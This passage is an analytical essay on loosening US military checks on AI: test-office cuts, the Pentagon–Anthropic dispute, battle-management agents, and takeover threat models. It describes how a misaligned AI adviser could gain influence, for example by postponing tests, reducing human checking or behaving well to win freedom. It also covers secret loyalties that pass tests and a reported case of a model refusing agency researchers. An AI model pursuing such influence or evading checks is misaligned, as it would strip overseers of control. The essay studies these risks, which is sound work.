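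Israel partly restored the limits it had loosened. The New York Times found in a 2024 investigation that from November 2023, as criticism grew and the army tried to save ammunition, it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. The rules still allowed far more harm than the prewar rules had. There is no comparable public evidence that analysts got more time to check each name.

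The American response to Minab has been mixed. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which tells staff to avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight and has new material on reducing civilian harm, though NDTV says it is unclear whether this reflects the Iran war. Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm in October. But Hegseth's advisers told staff they meant to withhold the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times, and it had apparently not appeared by early December. Both chambers' draft defence bills would press for its release.

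Military forces restored checks most fully when their own weapons' failures harmed them and their members could see the harm. Outside pressure achieved less. A misaligned target-finding AI that won battles would give its users no such reason to restore a check they had dropped, even if it was steadily gaining influence over what they attacked.

The clearest practical change since Minab is new software. Palantir has built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. These tools could save lives, since a comparison with public maps might have revealed the school. But they also shift more of the checking to Maven, when investigators had reportedly found that people already relied on AI too much.

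## Is the United States loosening its own checks?

The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff before the war with Iran began, and in the same year it cut the office that oversees weapons tests. Since then it has told officials to record delay as a risk, and has shut out an AI company that refused two uses of its model. Most of the formal rules remain in force, but fewer independent people now apply them, and in some areas officials who want to say no must justify it more fully.

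### The cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate every function that was redundant or that the law did not require. He cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and ended the work of most of its contractors, between 100 and 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In June 2026 GAO published an audit of the office's authorised civilian posts, some of which appear here:

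| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole drop. Before the cuts, the office had about three programmes for each civilian post. With the shorter list, it had almost six per post in June 2025 and just under four by January 2026. If it had kept all 265 programmes, the January figure would have been almost six. The land warfare team, which would presumably oversee the Army's loitering munition, had barely recovered from the cuts.

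The Pentagon argues that the office duplicated work, since the services already evaluate their own trials. Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, a former senior official said that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services have plenty of testers, and that a change in test standards would be more serious. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, called the office an honest broker but also burdensome, and thought some scaling back might make sense.

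But a second opinion is useful partly because it duplicates the first. Suppose a service's testers miss one serious flaw in ten, and the test office misses three in ten of those the testers miss. Together they miss 3% of serious flaws. If the office's overworked staff start to miss six in ten, the share missed doubles to 6%, even though the service's own testing is as good as before. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, made a related point about motive, saying that a weapon's managers and builders may not tell you whether they tested it properly.

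According to GAO, the office's staff reported problems soon after the cuts. They had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and having less secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. They also feared that the services would use the middle tier of acquisition, the faster buying route, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. These are the views of people whose office had just shrunk, but GAO also concluded that the office had less capacity to oversee tests.

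The public can also see less. Lawmakers wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. They also cite GAO's finding that only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February. Congress had already responded in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The lawmakers say the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement and has never produced an analysis to justify the cuts.

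### The January strategy and the voluntary safeguards

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. It set new timelines for AI projects and directed officials to measure how much each new capability helps the mission. It also changed the meaning of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its work to make AI safe and trustworthy. In 2022 the department had presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming people's hesitancy. Under the new strategy, GAO reports, responsible AI requires models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

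The strategy's best-known claim is that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. That is plausible for a target-finding system that sometimes ranks a lorry above a headquarters, provided someone checks its list of targets. It is much less plausible for a model with access to a corps's plans and networks, because nobody yet knows how much harm it might do if its aims were wrong.

The responsible-AI safeguards were weak before the strategy appeared. They consist mainly of six tenets in a 2021 memo, which cover oversight, verification, monitoring and similar matters. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review, told NPR that the memo is not a formal instruction. Her team surveyed ten officials, each working on one AI project, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives some of their answers:

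- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

The six who had identified risks may be the more careful ones, since every weapon carries risks. The other two answers are more worrying, although some projects were at an early stage and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Ten of 378 projects also cannot represent the whole department.

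These tenets matter for the corps commander's target-finder because Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only advises. But the Pentagon has been slow to staff the division that helps teams apply them. It agreed with GAO that it should address the staff shortage, but had not done so by 22 October. The division has also lost standing, because the chief digital and AI officer, who oversees it, stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense in August 2025. That officer now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who has been one of the Pentagon's most prominent critics of restrictions on military AI.

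### When AI starts the action

A new chapter in the April 2026 targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions under human monitoring. According to NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, the chapter contrasts this with current practice, in which a human initiates them. Under that arrangement, an officer supervising the commander's target-finder would be in the same position as the Patriot's operators in automatic mode.

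The doctrine does not approve any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still applies. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years of work and drew on exercises and wargames. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, which is consistent with the new chapter because the official was describing the present. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation cannot replace human thinking.

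The doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. Although the document is unclassified, the latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders learned of the new chapter only because Bloomberg obtained it.

### Delay as an operational risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 changes how officials approve systems that detect or shoot down drones. It does not change the rules for using them. Besides the ten-day legal reviews and the ban on needless repeat safety reviews, ExecutiveGov lists several new requirements:

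- Each approval step must have a responsible owner and a deadline.
- Officials must use evidence from any other service or agency that has already cleared the same equipment for the same use.
- If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim approvals while others finish the paperwork.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
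- If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

The corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Much of this is sensible. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and a base commander who waits six months for permission to use a tested jammer is taking a risk, even if no one records it. Counter-drone weapons also target machines, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts many such defences from senior review if a person supervises them.

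However, the incentives favor approval. An official who refuses must justify the decision to people whose job is to field these systems, while ExecutiveGov lists no similar duty for one who approves. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new jammer will interfere with friendly aircraft. She will have to write an explanation if she refuses, but if she approves, there is a 95% chance that nobody will ever ask for one. Also requiring signed reasons for doubtful approvals would remove much of this bias with little added delay.

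The memo applies only to counter-drone systems. The same rules would be much riskier if the Pentagon adopted them for AI that finds targets or plans operations, because a wrong aim is far harder to see than a delay.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's model, Claude, was soon widely used for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that US forces also used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to limit what they did.

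The Pentagon then asked the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and the dispute went to court:

1. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and did so formally on 3 March under two separate laws.
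2. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the designations in a federal court in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The California judge issued a temporary order in its favour, but the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case.
3. In August the California judge ruled for Anthropic. She found that the designation before her broke the law it relied on and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
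4. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
5. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

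The two rulings differ mainly because they apply different laws. The appeals court accepted that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, and did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court held the law in its own case to require only a reasonable judgment that the product was a risk. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law in the appeals case required malice too. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

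### Who should decide when AI is reliable enough?

Anthropic argues that a developer should be able to refuse uses its product is not ready for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The company trained the model and has seen more of its failures than any customer has. The Pentagon's most detailed rules for testing AI do not cover generative models, so the Pentagon may have little evidence of its own to weigh against the developer's.

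The Pentagon replies that lawful military decisions belong to the government. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and commanders are accountable for what their weapons do. Officials told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Michael complained to CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two refusals Anthropic describes. Anthropic's general usage policy does ban designing weapons, although the company was reportedly prepared to relax its policy for the Pentagon.

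Seventeen former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties backed Anthropic in a brief on 20 October. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and argued that the reasons for it came afterwards. They also warned that companies cannot promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

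The Pentagon has the better claim to decide which lawful operations to carry out. A supplier with a veto over each mission would be an odd check, because the public did not choose it and it might act from commercial motives. But officials with the authority to decide can still misjudge a model's reliability. The Pentagon could also have chosen another supplier without applying a label that discourages its contractors from using Claude. Neither side is a disinterested judge of the model, since Anthropic has a reputation to protect and the Pentagon wants to use AI quickly. A well-staffed test office with access to the model would be a better judge than either, which is another reason to regret the cuts.

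To a commander, a model that refuses a lawful order looks misaligned. In this dispute, the Pentagon was therefore withholding work from an AI partly because it doubted that the AI would do what commanders wanted. This resembles the brake view, but it screens out models that reveal a conflict with their users by refusing openly. It could miss a misaligned model that was trying to gain access, because that model would have every reason to comply.

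Even this restraint had exceptions, since the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael called Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws, "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. By November he was saying the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities or for the tasks Anthropic had refused.

### Resistance in Congress

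The defence bill for fiscal 2027 is Congress's main chance to respond. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), the day before Trump signed NSPM-11. A Senate panel also approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

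The bill would both restrain the Pentagon and speed up its adoption of AI. The two chambers' drafts provide for the reporting of AI incidents, but also for rapid deployment of models and a command for autonomous warfare. Many legislators seem to want faster adoption and more information about it, which would leave most decisions with the Pentagon.

Negotiators were still working on a joint text in the second half of November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over on 3 January 2027, and any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse. Disagreements over total defence spending and the possibility of more military action against Iran make the outcome uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

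The change of control may matter more than the bill. Greenberg Traurig expects Senator Jack Reed to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. In September, Reed and two other senators wrote that recent events worried them that agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. Reed also wants Congress to set clearer guardrails for military AI. As chairman, he could summon officials and demand documents, but a new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

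### Faster checks or fewer checks?

On a charitable reading, the Pentagon is replacing slow procedures with faster ones, and GAO's work partly supports this. In December 2025, GAO found that most Pentagon testing policies lagged behind the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' opinions throughout. Adopting these practices could make testing faster and more useful. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*.

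But the Pentagon cut the old oversight before it wrote the new policies. Hegseth's order took effect within weeks in 2025. More than a year later, according to the lawmakers' August letter, neither the Pentagon nor the services had addressed any of the 13 recommendations. The instruction on software that followed in September does build testing into each update, so the charitable reading fits software better than weapons as a whole.

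A faster check is as good as a slow one if someone with no stake in the weapon still examines the evidence and can object. Sharing safety reviews between services can meet this standard if the system and its use are the same. Cutting the test office's staff does not, because the work passes to the services that want the weapons. The January strategy also fails it by excluding models whose suppliers set limits, unless the Pentagon assesses those limits in some other way. On this evidence, the United States is loosening its checks, though more by weakening independent scrutiny than by repealing rules.

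The loss is probably modest for ordinary faults, because the services' testers or the troops will find many of them. It is greater for misalignment, because detecting it would take people with time, unusual skills and no stake in a favourable result. The test office has begun to refill its posts, but LaPlante described its former experts as "people you can't just grab off the street".

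## Could a misaligned AI gain power without passing a weapons review?

A misaligned AI could gain considerable influence in an armed force without controlling any weapons. The strictest American rules apply to weapons, but the Pentagon is also putting AI into headquarters, networks and offices, where the reviews are lighter and mostly concern security. It is much less certain that an AI could turn this influence into power that people could not take back.

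### Four areas of influence

| Area | Example | Main reviews | How easily people can reverse its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A loitering munition that picks its own targets | Directive 3000.09, weapons tests, legal review | They can withdraw the weapon, but cannot undo a strike |
| Decision support | Software that finds targets and proposes plans | Security authorisation, software tests, voluntary responsible-AI tenets | Hard once the staff who did the work have gone |
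| Software and networks | Agents that write code or defend a network | Security authorisation, human approval of critical changes | They can switch off the agent, but must then find everything it changed |
| Administration | A chatbot that drafts reports and contracts | Security certification, rules for users | Easy for each task, harder as habits form |

Weapons reviews are strictest where a mistake would kill people soonest, which makes sense for malfunctions. The danger from a misaligned AI depends more on how many decisions it affects and how hard it is to remove. An AI adviser can affect a whole campaign, while a munition confined to a set area can do terrible harm only within that area.

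### An office tool with two million users

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

The growth is real, but "every day" is probably an exaggeration. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) reported the same month that just over 1.6 million people had used the service since it opened. If 1.5 million were using it daily, almost everyone who had ever tried it would have been returning every day. Rogelberg (2026) also points out, in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, that 1.5 million was only about 43% of the workforce and that the quality of the work was unproven. Use has kept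 growing since. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the Pentagon counted 1.7 million users when it announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok. Graham (2026) gives the latest figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

The main approval behind GenAI.mil seems to be for security. CDAO describes its tools as certified safe for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. That certification covers the risk of leaks, not a model's goals. Michael said the rules on using AI had been unclear before the launch, "so we just blew through that". The department has since written policies, which he compared to the rules for a web browser. About 50,000 people had signed up for training, or one for every 30 of the users he claimed.

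The comparison with a browser is reasonable for writing a job description, but less so for another of Michael's examples, an annual report to Congress that staff could draft in five hours instead of 200. Legislators rely on such reports to oversee the Pentagon, including its use of AI. A misaligned model drafting these reports could affect what legislators learn, and a busy official might check the draft for errors without noticing what it left out. There is no public sign that this has happened.

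AI may also come to influence the approvals. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is exploring AI for drafting contracts and giving legal advice, with people still involved, and is testing it to speed up the approval of software for military networks. This clerical help could save months, but AI would then be helping to prepare the reviews used to decide which AI systems can run on those networks.

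### Agents for battle management

In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project aims to embed agents in command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) described the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

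Officials say that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. If so, it does not need senior review under Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapon systems. The Department of War promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, but did not say which office must approve the agents or what standard they must meet. It may have kept those details secret.

Maven came into wide use before the Pentagon made it a formal programme. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that change in a memo of 9 March 2026, and Bloomberg (2026) reports that it was meant to allow rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. By then American forces had used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In May Stanley put its users at over 50,000, including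 the president. Maven had been tested in years of exercises, but if stricter tests now exposed a serious fault, commanders would find it very hard to stop using the system.

The Pentagon can also waive many of the checks on advisory software. The January strategy lists network authorisations, testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. The board therefore cannot waive Congress's law on operational testing of major weapons programmes, but it can waive most rules for decision-support systems, because they are departmental policy.

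### Agents on the Army's networks

Army Cyber Command is building a set of AI agents to help run, defend and attack networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that a person still checks all the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His staff monitor how the agents perform, retrain them when necessary and decide which tasks they may do alone.

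This is how a careful manager would treat a new employee, and it should catch agents that are merely incompetent. It protects less against an agent that behaves well in order to gain more freedom. Eubank's staff are also under pressure to move quickly. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said on the same panel that the service "can't shy away" from AI because of fears, since attackers will use it anyway.

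MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built in a tent at Fort Campbell, that cut the time for one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. A unit that gets used to saving that much time will not want to give up the agent. Directive 3000.09 does not cover these agents because it excludes cyber capabilities.

### Can an army take the work back?

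The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a rough test of whether the Pentagon could remove an AI it no longer wanted. Claude had been the only frontier model available in Maven, because few models could run on classified networks. In February, President Trump gave agencies six months to stop using it. Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to another model, according to CSIS. By November, Michael said, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude for war activities.

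So the Pentagon could remove a particular model, but only slowly, even though its leaders badly wanted to. It has since brought in several suppliers, which should make the next removal easier. But replacing one company's model with another's is different from giving the work back to people.

CSIS estimates that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war were ten times what had been possible before Maven. If commanders had switched Maven off on the second day, they might have struck only about 100. They would also have struggled to return to the old methods. According to Defense One, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and is expanding into logistics, readiness and budgets. An army that used Maven to do the work of 2,000 people with 20 could not recruit and train the rest in a week.

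### What writers on AI takeover expect of armies

Three works from 2025 describe different ways AI could lead to a loss of human control. In each, armed forces are an obstacle at first.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. The three warn that AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. Someone might also give an AI a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to the systems it helped build. Because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, plotters would not need to control a whole army.

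Military caution slows an AI-enabled coup as long as soldiers who can refuse orders hold the weapons. But an AI with a secret loyalty could pass the tests, just as one with a hidden trigger could, and a leader who declared an emergency could weaken the checks. The plotters would also be taking a risk with alignment, because they would have to trust the AI with the same powers a misaligned system would need to take over.

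In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process that requires neither a plot nor a power-seeking AI. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. As AI replaces that work, organisations that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. Aligning each AI with its developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces, predicting that their leaders will conclude that faster and cheaper AI should replace human operators.

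On this account, military caution gradually weakens. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms will invest less in human skills once they expect to automate a job, even before the AI is ready. Likewise, an army that expected software to take over targeting would have less reason to train analysts, so it would have fewer people able to check the software when it arrived.

The claim that this must happen is the weak point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, armies might settle on using AI for some jobs and people for the rest. Armed forces also sometimes turn down useful machines for long periods, as the Navy did with strike drones. But an army could lose the ability to work without AI even if it kept some of its people.

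The *AI 2027* scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines events moving much faster. At first, the Pentagon's bureaucracy and procurement process slow its use of a leading company's AI. Meanwhile, the company uses AI to speed up its own research, and its models become far more capable and eventually misaligned. In one of two endings, American leaders give a misaligned system wide authority, including over new weapons, because they fear China will get ahead.

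In that story, military caution slows the AI, but the AI bypasses it by first becoming powerful inside a company. Fear of a rival then weakens the caution that remains. The scenario is a fictional forecast, so it is not evidence that leaders would behave this way. But it illustrates that every check described so far applies only to systems that enter the army.

### Where an AI's plans could fail

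The best argument that military caution is a brake starts with the Pentagon's inefficiency. CSIS says the Navy, the Air Force and the Army are each building their own command software, and regards this as a serious weakness. It would also hinder a misaligned AI, because a model inside one service's system could not see or direct everything in the others. Secret work runs on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems. Buying AI and getting permission to run it on the Pentagon's networks can take 18 months. People still load, guard and fire most weapons, and Michael said in June that experts draw up target lists "independent of AI", though press reports on Maven had suggested otherwise.

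If a misaligned AI's plan needed the cooperation of several organisations, each would have a chance to notice that something was wrong. But they would add little protection if they all checked their instructions with copies of the same model, just as the Minab reviewers added little by relying on the same database entry. Using models from different companies would help, provided the models did not share the same faults.

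The larger problem is that the Pentagon is trying to remove most of these obstacles. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, wants a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions and actions. Under the January strategy, officials who deny his office data must justify the refusal within seven days, and new models should reach troops within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon often has good reasons for these changes. Better connections between databases might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, but they would also extend the reach of any AI with access to them.

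### An adviser needs no trigger

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Iran war, wrote in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). He could keep that promise and still lose influence to a trusted adviser, because people usually choose among the options they are given.

Suppose a corps commander's staff ask an AI which analysts they can spare, which software contract to renew and which tests to run first. Each answer is sensible and an officer approves it. After a year the AI has access to more data, fewer people check its work, and the staff have postponed the tests most likely to reveal misalignment. Nobody has broken a rule or given the AI a weapon. An honest adviser that wanted only to save money might have recommended the same things, so the record would not show whether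 the AI was misaligned.

An AI adviser's influence has limits. The commander has other advisers, rival contractors want her money, and advice that kept leading to defeats would lose her trust. She could also overrule the AI at any time, at least while her staff could still do the work without it. Its influence becomes dangerous once overruling it would do more damage than she is willing to accept, as switching off Maven in the middle of a campaign might.

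### When delay backfires

Delay normally helps. If companies release a new generation of models every six months, an army that takes 18 months to approve one will be using a model three generations old. Researchers will have had time to find its faults, and it will probably be less capable of deception than the newest models. The 30-day target in the January strategy removes most of this advantage.

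But caution can postpone adoption until AI is more dangerous. Suppose an army refuses AI advisers from 2026 until 2030, then begins to lose a war and adopts the best one available. It would skip eight generations of models, so its officers would never have seen the earlier ones make obvious mistakes and would have no tested way of limiting the new one. An army that had started in 2026 would have learned from weaker systems, though it might also have grown dependent on them.

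Pentagon officials usually object to delay on different grounds, arguing that rivals will not wait. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer called a slowdown in AI development "unilateral disarmament", Graham reported. The argument from inexperience is more useful to a cautious commander, because she can act on it without giving AI more power. CSIS wants the armed forces to experiment with autonomy in exercises now, then study how the systems behaved and where they failed. The commander could do the same with her target-finder, keeping it away from real operations and training her analysts to work without it.

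Whether an army should wait also depends on how quickly verification improves. If researchers learn to verify a model's aims by 2030, an army that waited will have avoided four years of risk. But the decision will become harder if models get better at hiding their aims faster than researchers get better at finding them.
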